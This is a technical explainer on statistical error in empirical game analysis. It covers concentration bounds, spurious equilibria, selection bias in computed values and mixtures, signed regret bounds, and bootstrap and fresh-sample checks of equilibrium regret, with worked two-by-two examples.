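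This calculation assumes that the analyst knows the variances. Cousins and colleagues also give a version that estimates them from the same data, but its margin is wider. After 1,000 games in each of 100 cells, that margin is 4.6 percentage points for a cell with a 95 per cent win rate and 8.3 points for a cell with a 50 per cent win rate. Hoeffding's margin is 6.4 points for both.

An analyst who only counts wins can more simply compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each cell with a failure probability of d/k. These intervals account for the variance automatically. In the ten-by-ten example, about 1,230 games are enough for a margin of five points in an even matchup, roughly a quarter fewer than Hoeffding's bound requires. Bennett's bound is more useful for payoffs such as profits, which may have a huge possible range but usually fall within a small part of it.

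Areyan Viqueria and colleagues also tried to avoid correcting for each cell separately. They used Rademacher averages, which measure how closely the results in any cell can match a random sequence of pluses and minuses. This gives one margin for the whole table, using a formula that does not include the number of cells. But the formula has larger constants, and they calculate that with a failure probability of 10 per cent, it can be tighter than Hoeffding's bound only in games with at least 50 million payoffs.

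### Spurious equilibria and larger samples

As the number of simulated games grows, ε shrinks towards zero, and so does the regret of any equilibrium the analyst computes. Wellman and colleagues credit Vorobeychik (2010) with an early proof that the empirical game converges to the true one, and say the two games have the same equilibria in the limit of infinitely many simulations. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, as perfect precision in the limit, meaning that the equilibria the analyst finds are eventually correct.

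The narrower description is safer for large but finite samples. Suppose every cell of a two-by-two game has a true win probability of 0.50. Every pair of strategies is then an equilibrium. Win rates from a finite number of games will rarely all tie, so the empirical game usually has just one equilibrium, even after a million games per cell. That equilibrium is also one of the true game's equilibria, but the analyst can find the others only by accepting approximate equilibria, as in the containment result.

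Wellman and colleagues measure these two kinds of error with precision and recall. Precision is the share of equilibria in the empirical game that are also equilibria of the true game, and recall is the share of true equilibria that appear in the empirical game. These measures suit pure equilibria better than mixed ones. In the table of 66, 38, 43 and 58 wins, the computed mixtures are not exactly right, so precision and recall are both zero, even though neither side could gain even half a percentage point by switching.

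Wellman and colleagues simulated auctions to see how sample size affects the number of spurious equilibria. The auctions had three bidders, four goods and three bidding strategies, which give 27 combinations of pure strategies. They generated 100 random games and sampled each combination 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 times. At each sample size, they counted how often each combination passed as an approximate equilibrium, with a tolerance based on Bennett's inequality. They treated estimates from 10,000 samples as the ground truth. Many spurious equilibria appeared at 100 samples, and their number fell steadily as the sample size increased.

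Part of that fall comes from the tolerance, which narrows as data accumulate. With 100 samples, the tolerance has to be wide to avoid rejecting a true equilibrium, so it also admits many combinations that are not equilibria. An analyst who looked only for exact equilibria would find fewer spurious ones but might miss a real one.

### Why the bound is usually loose

In the two-by-two example, an analyst with 100 games per cell and no knowledge of the true matrix can guarantee very little. Hoeffding's bound with the Bonferroni correction gives a uniform error of at most 0.159 with 95 per cent confidence, so the regret is at most 0.32. But no pair of strategies in the true game has a regret above 0.20, so even strategies picked at random would meet this guarantee. Knowing the actual errors lowers the bound to 0.12, still about 33 times the true regret.

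The error bound was also far larger than the actual error in a small auction that Wellman and colleagues solved exactly. They sampled each cell 20 times, and Bennett's inequality with the true variance gave a uniform error bound of 5.63, although the payoffs ranged only from 1.71 to 5.68. The largest actual error was 0.25, and the equilibrium computed from the samples had a true regret of 0.01.

Some of this looseness comes from the sample-size formulas, which must hold even for the worst distribution of payoffs and an unlucky draw. The rest comes from the two-epsilon bound, which assumes that every error is as large as the largest one and has the most harmful sign. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) proves a sharper result that avoids this second problem.

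Their lemma starts from the fact that a row's payoff depends on each column only as much as the column side plays it. For each row, take the errors (estimate minus truth) and average them using the column side's computed mixture as the weights. In the example:

- row 1: 0.465 × 0.06 − 0.535 × 0.02 = 0.0172
- row 2: −0.465 × 0.02 + 0.535 × 0.03 = 0.0067

The error of 0.06 in row 1 shrinks to 0.0172 because the column side plays column 1 less than half the time and the error in column 2 has the opposite sign. An error in a column that the column side never plays would have no effect on the row side's regret.

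Both rows look better than they are, but this shared optimism gives the row side no reason to switch. Only the difference matters. The row side's own mixture has an average error of 0.349 × 0.0172 + 0.651 × 0.0067 = 0.0104. The two rows tie in the empirical game, so the true gain from switching to row 2 is 0.0104 − 0.0067 = 0.0037. In general:

row side's regret ≤ average error of its mixture − lowest average error of any row

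The formula follows because each true payoff is the estimated payoff minus its average error, and no row beats the mixture in the empirical game. When every row ties with the mixture, as here, the two sides of the formula are equal. If a row earns less than the mixture in the empirical game, the difference in their average errors must exceed that gap before switching to the row brings any gain, so the true regret may be lower than the formula gives.

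Lanier and colleagues also give a simpler bound that ignores the signs of the errors. For each row, it averages the absolute errors over the opponent's mixture, then doubles the largest average. The table compares these bounds for the example, with the column side's figures calculated the same way.

| | Row side | Column side |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the largest error | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Twice the largest opponent-weighted error | 0.077 | 0.068 |
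| Signed bound | 0.0037 | 0.0022 |
| True regret | 0.0037 | 0.0022 |

Most of the improvement here comes from using the signs of the errors, and experiments by Lanier and colleagues also show a larger gain when the bound uses them. They ran 240 tests on three artificial games with 21 strategies per side, including a version of Colonel Blotto. The standard bound, twice the largest error, overstated the true regret by an average factor of between 12 and 23, depending on the game. Weighting the errors by the opponent's mixture reduced this to between 4 and 11, and using the signs as well reduced it to between 2 and 6. The signed bound was therefore four to six times tighter than the standard bound, while the bound that used only weighting was a little more than twice as tight.

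These gains may be smaller in an ordinary table. Lanier and colleagues simulated between 5 and 70 per cent of the cells and predicted the rest with a model. Their method deliberately tolerates large errors in cells that the equilibrium hardly uses, and those errors inflate the standard bound. If every cell has the same number of games, the unused cells are no less accurate than the others, so ignoring them helps less.

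### A certificate from simulated payoffs

The opponent-weighted and signed bounds contain the actual payoff errors, so they can explain why an equilibrium is better than the standard bound suggests, but an analyst who doesn't know the true game cannot calculate them. In the paper by Lanier and colleagues, only a separate and much looser bound, which they call a certificate, needs no access to the true payoffs, although the conclusion describes the tighter bounds that way.

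The certificate relies on the same asymmetry as the signed bound. Regret arises when the estimates understate an alternative or overstate the equilibrium mixture. To rule out understating an alternative, the analyst temporarily gives every unsimulated cell the highest possible payoff, which for win probabilities is a certain win for whichever side is considering a switch. The analyst then calculates the most that either side could appear to gain by switching and adds an allowance for noise in the simulated cells. Every cell where both sides' equilibrium strategies meet must be simulated, because a prediction there could overstate the equilibrium payoff without the error being detectable in the data.

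To keep the optimistic payoffs from inflating the result, the analyst needs to simulate every cell that either side could reach by switching alone. These are all the cells in columns that the column side plays, and all the cells in rows that the row side plays. If the row side has n strategies and plays r of them, and the column side has m strategies and plays s of them, the number of cells is:

ns + mr − rs

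For a ten-by-ten table in which each side mixes two strategies, this gives 20 + 20 − 4 = 36 cells. Errors in the other 64 can change which equilibrium the solver finds, but they cannot affect its regret. At 1,660 games per cell, the analyst could reach the same guarantee with about 60,000 games instead of 166,000. The correction must still allow for all 100 cells, because the data determine which 36 are needed. If the solution moves to other strategies, the analyst has to simulate their cells too. This approach saves few games when the equilibrium uses many strategies. In the Blotto game, each side mixed 12 of its 21 strategies, so 360 of the 441 cells mattered.

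Lanier and colleagues calculated the certificate in 48 runs, and it held in all of them but was too loose to be informative. Payoffs ran from 0 to 1, and the certificate averaged about 0.94 in two of the games and 0.52 in Blotto, while the average true regret was between 0.02 and 0.06. Each simulated cell had only four visits, and with four visits the noise allowance alone is 0.48.

More simulations per cell would tighten this limit but take much more computation. For the two games with 80 relevant cells, Lanier and colleagues calculate the following requirements for covering all of those cells.

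| Guaranteed regret | Visits per cell | Total for 80 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 1,280 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 8,080 |
| 0.05 | 408 | 32,640 |

The random noise in these games had a standard deviation of 0.10. A win-or-loss result in an even matchup has a standard deviation of 0.50. The number of visits needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so win counts would need about 25 times as many visits. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.05 would then take roughly 10,000 games in each of the 80 cells.

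## Which parts of a computed equilibrium are biased or unstable

The regret bounds cover the worst case, but in an ordinary sample some parts of a solution are much more reliable than others. The computed value of the game is usually close to the truth. The mixture for each side can be far from it, and the regret figure is misleading unless the analyst measures it on new games. These problems arise even when every win rate is an unbiased estimate, because solving a game picks out the strategies that did best, and some of them did well by luck.

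### Picking the best of several estimates

Suppose two strategies each win half their games against the same opponent, and the analyst runs 100 games with each. Each estimated win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The higher of the two estimates is on average 0.56 standard errors above the true rate, or 52.8 per cent. With ten such strategies, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, or 57.7 per cent.

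Choosing the strategy with the highest simulated win rate biases that rate upward, because the choice favours strategies that were lucky in the simulation. If the analyst names one strategy in advance, its simulated win rate is right on average. More games shrink the bias slowly. If ten strategies would each win half their games in the long run, the best of them still shows a win rate of 52.4 per cent on average after 1,000 games each, but it would win only about half the time in a new set of games.

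The bias is smaller when the strategies really differ in strength, because luck then has less effect on which one comes first. If the true win rates of two strategies are 55 and 45 per cent, the winner of a 100-game comparison has an observed win rate about one point above its true rate, on average.

Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for selecting the strategy with the highest estimated win rate. If ten strategies all have a true win rate of 50 per cent, a 95 per cent interval around the highest estimate contains the true rate only about three quarters of the time.

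### Two sides choosing from the same noise

If only the row side has a choice, it picks the highest win rate, so the computed value is too high. With ten equal rows and a single column, the value averages 57.7 per cent. If only the column side has a choice, it picks the lowest of ten win rates, and the value averages 42.3 per cent. When both sides choose, the two biases oppose each other, and the direction of the net bias depends on the game.

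*The value of random zero-sum games* (Cosson and Massoulié, 2026) studies payoff tables of pure noise, where every payoff is an independent draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. Swapping the two sides and reversing the sign of every payoff reverses the sign of the game's value. In a square table, the swapped version is as likely as the original, so the value averages zero.

On average, a rectangular table favours the side with more strategies, which has more chances to find a lucky one. If one side has n strategies and the other has n + λ√n, the expected value is of order λ/n and its random variation is of order 1/n, so even a small difference in the number of strategies matters. Cosson and Massoulié also describe a 1966 result by Thomas Cover on how often noise favours each side. With 20 strategies against 10, noise favours the larger side 97 per cent of the time, which is the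 chance of fewer than 20 heads in 29 coin tosses. An analyst who sampled a game in which every matchup was even would therefore almost always conclude that the side with 20 strategies had the advantage.

In the running example, each player has two strategies, and the opposing effects nearly cancel. With 100 games per cell, the computed value averages about 49.9 per cent, while the true value is 50 per cent.

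Even when the computed value is an unbiased estimate of the true value, it overstates, on average, what the row side's computed mixture guarantees. No mixture can guarantee the row side more than the true value, and a slightly wrong one guarantees less. In the earlier table of 66, 38, 43 and 58 wins, the computed value was 51.0 per cent, but under the true win probabilities the row side's computed mixture guarantees only 49.8 per cent.

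### Regret on the data that produced the equilibrium

Suppose the analyst already suspects the true equilibrium of the running example, (1/3, 2/3) for the row side and (1/2, 1/2) for the column side, and wants to check it with 100 games per cell. Its true regret is zero, but its estimated regret averages about 0.029. This happens because, in the sample, one row will almost always look better than the other against the column side's mixture, and one column will look better against the row side's.

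Estimated regret has the same upward bias for any pair of strategies the analyst chooses before seeing the data. The estimated gain from each possible switch is unbiased, but regret is the largest of these gains, and the largest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. Adding strategies to the table increases the bias, since each one is another switch that could look profitable by chance.

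The solver chooses the mixtures in a computed equilibrium so that no player can gain in the estimated table by switching strategies. Their regret in that table is therefore zero by construction, however few games the analyst ran. If the solver stops early, some regret remains, but Lanier and colleagues treat it purely as a measure of solver error, and it contains no information about sampling error.

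The computed equilibrium has positive true regret, which averages between 0.03 and 0.04 in the running example with 100 games per cell. To estimate this regret, the analyst needs games that were not used to choose the mixtures, as the next section explains.

### Why the value is stable

Cousins and colleagues' bound limits the error in the value to the largest cell error, but the usual error is much smaller. When the errors are small and the true equilibrium is unique:

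change in value ≈ sum over all cells of xᵢyⱼ × (error in cell i, j)

Here xᵢ and yⱼ are the true equilibrium probabilities of row i and column j, so each error is weighted by how often its cell is played. The errors also shift the mixtures, but this hardly affects the value. At the true equilibrium, all the strategies a side uses earn the same payoff, so moving a little probability between them doesn't change that side's payoff if the opponent's mixture is fixed. The shifts affect the value only when both mixtures change, and that effect is a product of two small quantities.

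In the running example, the two cells of row 1 each have weight 1/6 and the two cells of row 2 each have weight 1/3. The table of 66, 38, 43 and 58 wins has payoff errors of 0.06, −0.02, −0.02 and 0.03. The formula gives an error in the game's value of 0.06/6 − 0.02/6 − 0.02/3 + 0.03/3 = 0.010, which matches the difference between the computed value of 0.510 and the true value of 0.500.

The formula also gives a standard error. If the cells are independent, the variance of the value is the sum of the cells' variances, each multiplied by its squared weight. With 100 games per cell:

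variance = (0.24/36 + 0.24/36 + 0.2475/9 + 0.2475/9)/100 = 0.00068

The equilibrium value has a standard error of 0.026, compared with about 0.05 for a single cell. This makes it about as precise as a win rate estimated from 370 games, close to the 400 in the whole table. If both sides mixed evenly over k strategies, the standard error would be 1/k of a single cell's. A pure equilibrium uses only one cell, so its value is no more precise than that cell's win rate.

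In practice the analyst has to use the computed mixtures and the observed win rates in this calculation. For the table of 66, 38, 43 and 58 wins, this again gives a standard error of 0.026 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.46 to 0.56.

### When the equilibrium is not unique

*Minimax asymptotics* (Meitz and Shapiro, 2025) analyses a broad class of problems in which one variable is chosen to minimise a sample average and another to maximise it. If the true solution is unique, the error in the estimated value becomes approximately normally distributed as the sample grows, under suitable regularity conditions. If there are several solutions, the limiting distribution is "typically non-Gaussian and rather complicated". Shapiro had already derived the limiting distribution in 2008 for problems like matrix games, where the expected payoff is linear in each player's mixed strategy.

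When a game has several equilibria, the estimated value depends in effect on a smaller game, in which each side chooses among its own equilibrium strategies and the payoffs are the sampling errors. In the example of ten equal rows against one column, every row is an equilibrium strategy. The row side therefore picks the row with the largest sampling error in its favor, which centers the usual confidence interval too high.

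In other games the interval is too wide. *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (Zhou, 2026) considers games with n strategies per side, where the payoffs are independent noise with standard deviation σ. For large n, the standard deviation of the game's value is about πσ/(2n). Putting the computed mixtures into the standard error formula gives πσ/n, twice as much. With 100 evenly matched strategies per side and 100 games per cell, the true standard deviation is about 0.08 percentage points, and the formula gives 0.16.

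Exact ties are rare among real strategies, but near-ties cause similar problems. If the payoffs of two strategies differ by much less than the standard error of the comparison, the analyst cannot reliably tell which is better, and the normal approximation will be poor without many more games.

### How the mixtures shift and jump

In the running example with 100 games per cell, the standard error is about 17 percentage points for the probability of playing row 1 and about 16 for the probability of playing column 1. These figures come from the same kind of small-error approximation as the 2.6-point standard error of the game's value.

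Sampling error moves the equilibrium mixture much further than the value because the two lines from the first section are shallow. The row side's chance of winning is 0.45 + 0.15x against column 1 and 0.55 − 0.15x against column 2, where x is the probability of row 1. The equilibrium is where the lines cross. Sampling errors raise or lower the lines by a few percentage points, and the height of the crossing, which is the value, moves by a similar or smaller amount. But an error of 0.05 in the gap between the lines shifts the crossing horizontally, changing x by 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. If all the payoff differences were half as large, the errors in the mixtures would double, while the standard error of the value would hardly change.

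A large enough error moves the crossing outside the range from 0 to 1, making the equilibrium pure. The table below compares two possible samples that differ only in row 2. It lists wins in the order row 1 column 1, row 1 column 2, row 2 column 1 and row 2 column 2.

| Wins per 100 games | Probability of row 1 | Probability of column 1 | Computed value | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40, 49, 51 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
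| 60, 40, 51, 49 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

In the second sample, column 2 looks better for the column side against both rows, so the column side always plays it. The row side replies with row 2, which appears to win 49 per cent of games against column 2, compared with 40 per cent for row 1. In the true game, row 2 wins 55 per cent against column 2 and 45 per cent against column 1. The column side could therefore gain ten percentage points by switching to column 1, so the true regret is 0.10. The largest cell error is 0.06, so the regret in this sample is close to the two-epsilon limit of 0.12.

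These samples differ in only four of 400 results, but the column player's equilibrium strategy changes from an even mixture to always playing column 2. This happens when the two win rates in row 2 change order. Their true difference is ten percentage points, and with 100 games per cell the standard error of the estimated difference is seven points, so the chance of a reversal is about 8 per cent. With 400 games per cell it would be 0.2 per cent. Reversals elsewhere in the table can also produce a pure equilibrium, and about one sample in ten has a pure equilibrium at 100 games per cell.

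The value changes continuously at these points. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) cites a formula by Shapley and Snow in which the value of any table equals the determinant of some square part of it, divided by the sum of that part's cofactors. For a two-by-two part with cells a, b, c and d, this is (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d). For a single cell, it is the number in that cell. When c and d are equal, the two-by-two formula gives d, which is also the value of the pure equilibrium, so the two formulas agree where one replaces the other.

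The standard error computed from the sample, however, jumps from about 0.03 in the first sample to 0.05 in the second, because the pure equilibrium puts all its weight on one cell.

Some changes in the support are harmless. Zhou describes a four-by-four game in which each side's optimal mixtures use only the first two strategies, and the first can have any share between one third and two thirds. An arbitrarily small change in the payoffs brings in a third strategy, but with an equally small share. The same change narrows the first strategy's optimal share to a single value close to two thirds. Counting the strategies in the support would show that a third had entered but would miss this larger effect.

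Noise alone can also exclude strategies from an equilibrium. Zhou proves that in a large square table of pure noise, about half of each side's strategies go unused. With 100 strategies per side, each equilibrium mixture typically uses between 43 and 57 of them. If all the matchups are truly even, the strategies are equally good, and chance determines which ones are used. For symmetric games, Cosson and Massoulié mention a related result by Brandl that the set of strategies used is equally likely to be any set with an odd number of strategies. With ten strategies, there are 512 such sets. A strategy's absence from a computed equilibrium is therefore weak evidence against it unless the payoff gaps are large compared with their standard errors.

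### Confidence intervals for the cells but not the value

*Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (Xiang, Wang and Cai, 2026) studies a setting in which two players learn the payoffs while playing. After each round, the players update the average payoff in every cell, compute a new equilibrium and mostly play it, with some random exploration so that every cell is sampled. The number of observations in a cell therefore depends on earlier results, so the usual theory for fixed samples doesn't apply directly.

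The main test without changing conditions used a two-by-two game with payoffs of 2 and 1 in the first row and 0.5 and 2 in the second, which gives a value of 1.4. Each of the 500 repetitions ran for 10,000 rounds. The 95 per cent Wald intervals for the four payoffs reached their nominal coverage. The computed mixtures approached the true ones, and the error in the estimated value shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

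Xiang and colleagues estimate the value by averaging the computed value over all rounds and adding a correction based on the difference between each observed payoff and its estimate. The correction gives more weight to pairs of strategies that are played more often in equilibrium than the players sampled them. They did not test an interval for the value, but plan to construct one with the bootstrap in future work.

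The theory behind the payoff intervals requires a unique equilibrium, because the equilibrium determines how often the players sample each cell. For the value estimate, it also requires either that the equilibrium probabilities stay away from zero or that small payoff changes do not alter the support. The latter is hard to check in practice. In an application to price competition between two hotels, Xiang and colleagues instead imposed a minimum probability on every strategy. They report that one hotel gains about $29.40 per transaction at the other's expense, but give no interval for this estimate.

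Their simulated game was also far from any jump. The noise in each observation had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the payoffs that determine the support differed by at least 1. In the running example, the smallest such difference is 0.10, and a single win or loss has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each cell would need 2,500 games to separate the payoffs as clearly as one observation did in their test. The good coverage in that test is therefore weak evidence of good coverage for tables of win rates in which a reversal is a real possibility.

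### Choosing a strategy from a noisy matrix

An analyst can report that an equilibrium is uncertain, but a player still has to choose a strategy, and the computed equilibrium is not always the best one. In the running example, two sides that ignored the data and tossed coins would have a regret of 0.025. With 100 games per cell, the computed equilibrium has a higher average regret, between 0.03 and 0.04. Coin tossing does well here partly because the true mixtures happen to be fairly even. With 400 games per cell, the average regret of the computed equilibrium falls to about 0.015, so using the data is better than tossing coins.

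Kiekintveld and Wellman (2008), in *Selecting Strategies Using Empirical Game Models*, studied this question by generating 2,500 games in each of three classes: games with random payoffs, games in which the players' interests coincide, and constant-sum games. Each game had two players with four strategies each and payoffs between 0 and 1. Each player saw the payoffs with separately drawn random errors, so the two worked from slightly different payoff tables when they made their single choice of strategy.

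The first experiment compared two rules on the random games. Under the first, a player chose the most stable pure equilibrium of their own noisy payoff table. Under the second, a player chose the best reply to an opponent who plays at random. Without noise, two players following the equilibrium rule earned about 0.83 each, and a player who switched to the other rule earned about 0.67. This advantage shrank as the noise increased, and once the standard deviation of the errors passed roughly 0.2, the best reply to random play was better whichever rule the opponent used. The experiment left out 612 games with no pure equilibrium, but Kiekintveld and Wellman report the same pattern when those games are included and in the other classes of games.

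The payoffs in these games were spread across the range from 0 to 1, while those in the running example span only 0.20. Scaled down to match, the threshold falls from a standard error of 0.2 to 0.04. For a win rate, that raises the number of games needed per cell from six to about 150. This is only a rough guide, since the games differ in size and structure.

A player can also take a middle course by predicting that the opponent will probably, but not certainly, play well. Kiekintveld and Wellman tested three ways of doing this:

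- giving each combination of pure strategies a higher probability the lower its regret
- mixing an approximate equilibrium with random play
- computing a logit equilibrium, in which both players choose better strategies more often but never choose any with certainty

Each method had a setting that moved its prediction between random play and an equilibrium. The player chose the best reply to that prediction. In every case, the best setting moved closer to random play as the noise increased.

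The logit method did best overall, and its advantage was clearest at moderate noise levels. When both players used it, neither could usually gain by switching to one of the other methods. The comparison used a setting chosen separately for each noise level, so a player who misjudged the noise might do less well. It also covered only four methods, including the best reply to random play, so a better one may exist.

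These results apply to a game played once. A best reply is usually a pure strategy, which an opponent can exploit if the game is repeated.

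## Measuring confidence in an equilibrium by resampling

A computed equilibrium has zero regret in the table that produced it, and worst-case bounds on its true regret are usually too wide to be useful. Simulating every game again and testing the original mixed strategies in the new table would give a more realistic estimate of regret, but it would double the number of simulations. An analyst who kept the individual game results can imitate a second run by resampling those results.

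### The regret bootstrap

Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman, in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games* (2014), adapted the bootstrap to the regret of an equilibrium. The analyst takes these steps:

1. Solve the empirical game and keep the resulting mixtures fixed.
2. In every cell, draw as many results as the cell contains, at random and with replacement, so that some results appear several times and others not at all.
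3. Average the redrawn results in each cell to get a new payoff matrix.
4. Calculate the regret of the fixed mixtures in the new matrix.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and take the 95th percentile of the regrets as an upper limit on the true regret.

The mixtures must stay fixed, because solving each redrawn matrix again would give zero regret every time. The empirical game differs from the true game by sampling error, and each redrawn matrix differs from the empirical game by an error of about the same size. The mixtures' regret in the redrawn matrices is therefore a guide to their regret in the true game.

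When every result is a win or a loss, redrawing a cell with 66 wins in 100 is the same as playing 100 new games with a win probability of 0.66. For the table of 66, 38, 43 and 58 wins, about half of the redrawn regrets are below 0.026, and the bootstrap limit, their 95th percentile, is about 0.06. The true regret is 0.004. For the unluckier sample of 60, 40, 51 and 49 wins, which has a pure equilibrium with a true regret of 0.10, the bootstrap limit rises to about 0.10. The bootstrap limit is therefore higher for the sample with the less reliable solution, while Hoeffding's worst-case guarantee is 0.32 for both samples because each has 100 games per cell.

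A similar contrast appears in the small auction that Wellman and colleagues solved exactly, in which two bidders each bid either 0.3 or 0.7 of a good's value to them. The empirical game, built from 20 samples per cell, has two pure equilibria, in which both bid the same fraction, and a mixed equilibrium, in which both bid 0.3 with probability 0.35. Wellman and colleagues tested the mixed one. In the first redrawn matrix, bidding 0.3 against this mixture earned 3.09 and bidding 0.7 earned 3.48. The mixture earned 3.35, so its regret was 0.14.

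Fifty bootstrap redraws of the data gave regrets with a median of 0.16, a mean of 0.24 and a 95 per cent limit of 0.72, compared with a true regret of 0.01. For this auction, the worst-case limit on the error in each payoff is 5.63, so the matching limit on regret is twice as large, at 11.26, which is almost three times the whole spread of the true payoffs. The bootstrap limit is far more informative, although with only 50 redraws it depends on the two or three largest values. A few thousand redraws would take little computing and give a steadier figure.

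This resampling has the same weakness as bootstrap intervals for a single win rate. A cell with no wins in the original simulations has no wins in any resample, so the method assigns no uncertainty to that payoff.

### Redrawing correlated payoffs

One run of a simulator usually gives a payoff to every player, and these payoffs are related because the players shared the same luck. Cassell (2014), in *Scaling Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, compares three ways of redrawing them:

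- Redraw each player's payoffs separately. This destroys the relation between them. In a win-or-loss game, the two sides' redrawn win rates would no longer add up to one.
- Redraw whole runs within each cell. If run 17 comes up, every player's payoff from run 17 goes into the new sample.
- Draw a single list of run numbers and use it in every cell. If run 17 comes up, run 17 of every cell goes in.

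The last two use what Wiedenbeck and colleagues call common indexing. Redrawing whole runs within each cell suits most simulations, because the random draws in different cells are normally independent. A single list for the whole table is right when runs with the same number used the same random seed in every cell. If shared seeds gave every pair of cells a correlation of 0.5, redrawing the cells separately would overstate the standard error of each payoff difference by about 40 per cent, and the limit on regret would be too high by a similar proportion.

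If the cells had separate seeds, using a single list of run numbers for all of them links unrelated results. Cassell did this anyway to save time, since a ten-by-ten table then needs one list per redraw instead of 100. He reports that his colleagues found no loss of accuracy in unpublished experiments. That is plausible, because the accidental correlations average zero and are typically only about 0.1 when each cell has 100 runs. The shortcut requires the same number of runs in every cell.

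### How often the true regret is below the limit

Wiedenbeck and colleagues knew of no theorem guaranteeing the bootstrap limit, so they tested it on games whose payoffs they knew. For each setting they generated 1,000 random games, added noise to the payoffs, solved the resulting empirical games and computed the limit for each equilibrium. If the method is well calibrated, the true regret should fall below the limit 95 per cent of the time.

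One class of artificial games had four players, four strategies and random payoffs, and the other consisted of congestion games with five players and three strategies. The researchers also used a simulator of how credit networks form, with six players and six strategies. Its exact payoffs were unknown, so they treated the averages of the full data set as the truth and drew smaller samples from that data. Payoffs in all three ran roughly from 0 to 100. The table shows how often the true regret was below the limit. For the artificial games, the results are from the highest of four noise levels.

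| Game and noise | Observations per combination | Pure equilibria | Mixed equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random payoffs, normal noise | 10 | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| Random payoffs, normal noise | 100 | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| Random payoffs, two-peaked noise | 10 | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| Random payoffs, two-peaked noise | 100 | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Congestion, normal noise | 10 | 92.8% | 96.6% |
| Congestion, normal noise | 100 | 97.2% | 94.1% |
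| Credit network | 10 | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Credit network | 100 | 97.1% | 92.7% |

Half of the 16 figures are below 95 per cent. If each comes from about 1,000 equilibria, its standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so 94.7 or 94.9 per cent is consistent with perfect calibration but 92.4 per cent is not. At 92.4 per cent, the true regret exceeds the limit in 7.6 per cent of cases, about one and a half times the intended 5 per cent.

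The limits were sometimes very high. For pure equilibria of the random games with normal noise, the limit was 34.4, about a third of the payoff range, with ten observations per combination. With 100 observations per combination, it was 1.5.

In the random games, the other percentiles of the bootstrap distribution also matched the true regrets well. They matched less well in the credit network, and adding data improved the match less. Wiedenbeck and colleagues suggest that this may be because all the credit network samples came from a single game, but they could not feasibly simulate enough other games to check.

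Coverage fell to 89 or 90 per cent in several tests where sampling usually stopped after five observations per combination. Wiedenbeck and colleagues attribute this to the small samples. But coverage was also only 90 per cent for one procedure in the noisiest random games, where that procedure used 94 observations on average. It stopped sampling once the bootstrap limit fell below a target, which favours samples that happen to make the limit too low.

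The tests support the bootstrap as a good approximation, with some doubt about very small samples. They did not include win-or-loss results, which are less smooth than the noise in these experiments. An analyst with few games per cell should therefore run a similar test on a made-up table of win probabilities.

### Normal and Bayesian alternatives

Reeves (2005), in *Generating Trading Agent Strategies*, had already proposed drawing new payoff matrices from normal distributions instead of from the recorded results. Each payoff's distribution is centred on the observed average, with a standard deviation equal to that average's standard error. For small samples, Reeves used the slightly wider t-distribution. The analyst can solve every new matrix to see how much the mixtures vary, or calculate the regret of one fixed candidate in each.

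Reeves suggested measuring confidence that the candidate is an exact equilibrium by the share of randomly drawn matrices in which it has zero regret. In a simplified version of a travel-booking contest between trading programs, with 35 strategies and 14,000 simulated games, that share was 15 per cent for one candidate. Wiedenbeck and colleagues object that this measure fails for mixed strategies, since even a true mixed equilibrium almost never has zero regret in a randomly drawn matrix.

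The objection does not apply to the rest of Reeves's method, since he also used the full distribution of regret to give probable limits. In the example, with 100 games per cell, normal draws and the bootstrap both give a limit of about 0.06. The bootstrap is more useful when payoffs are skewed or samples are too small for the normal curve to fit.

Reeves ignored correlations between payoffs from the same run. He considered his method conservative, because equilibria he judged stable with it tended not to change with more simulation. Whether ignoring the correlations is safe depends on the game. In a symmetric win-or-loss table, each match between two strategies raises one strategy's score and lowers the other's. Treating the two scores as independent makes the gap between them seem less variable than it is.

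Vorobeychik proposed a Bayesian method that calculates the probability that a candidate's regret is below a chosen tolerance, given the data and a prior distribution. According to Wiedenbeck and colleagues, the method gives tight results if the noise is normal and the observations are independent, but much weaker results without assumptions about the noise. They also note that neither Reeves's method nor Vorobeychik's came with an experimental test of its accuracy.

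For a table of wins and losses, a Bayesian calculation needs no assumption of normality. The analyst can start from a uniform prior, repeatedly draw each win probability from its updated Beta distribution, and count how often the candidate's regret is within the tolerance. For the table of 66, 38, 43 and 58 wins, the probability that the regret is at most 0.05 is about 90 per cent. This probability needs no correction for choosing the candidate from the same data, but it is reliable only if the prior is. If most matchups are close to even, a uniform prior gives too much weight to lopsided ones.

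### Testing the candidate on fresh games

The most direct check is to fix the mixtures and simulate new games. The analyst plays each row against the column side's mixture, drawing a column from that mixture for each game, and plays each column against the row side's mixture in the same way. The payoff of the row side's mixture is a weighted average of the results for its rows, so it needs no extra games. The estimated regret is the largest estimated gain from switching from a mixture to a single row or column.

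A ten-by-ten table has 100 cells, but this check needs only 20 payoffs, one for each row and column. By the Hoeffding and Bonferroni formula, estimating all 20 to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 1,340 games each, or 26,700 in all. The regret estimate is then within 0.10 of the truth. Filling the whole table with the same guarantee took 166,000 games. Finding the candidate may take far fewer games than filling the table did, since a poor candidate will fail the check.

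The estimated regret is still biased upward, but this makes the check conservative. The check is no longer valid if the analyst changes the mixtures after seeing the new results and tests them again on the same games, so a revised candidate needs another fresh sample.

Most of the 20 strategies are probably not the best reply, so simulating the same number of games for each is wasteful. In *Bounding Regret in Empirical Games*, Jecmen, Sinha and colleagues (2020) therefore treat the check as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to try next. Each possible switch of strategy corresponds to a machine, and the aim is to find the largest gain with as few simulations as possible.

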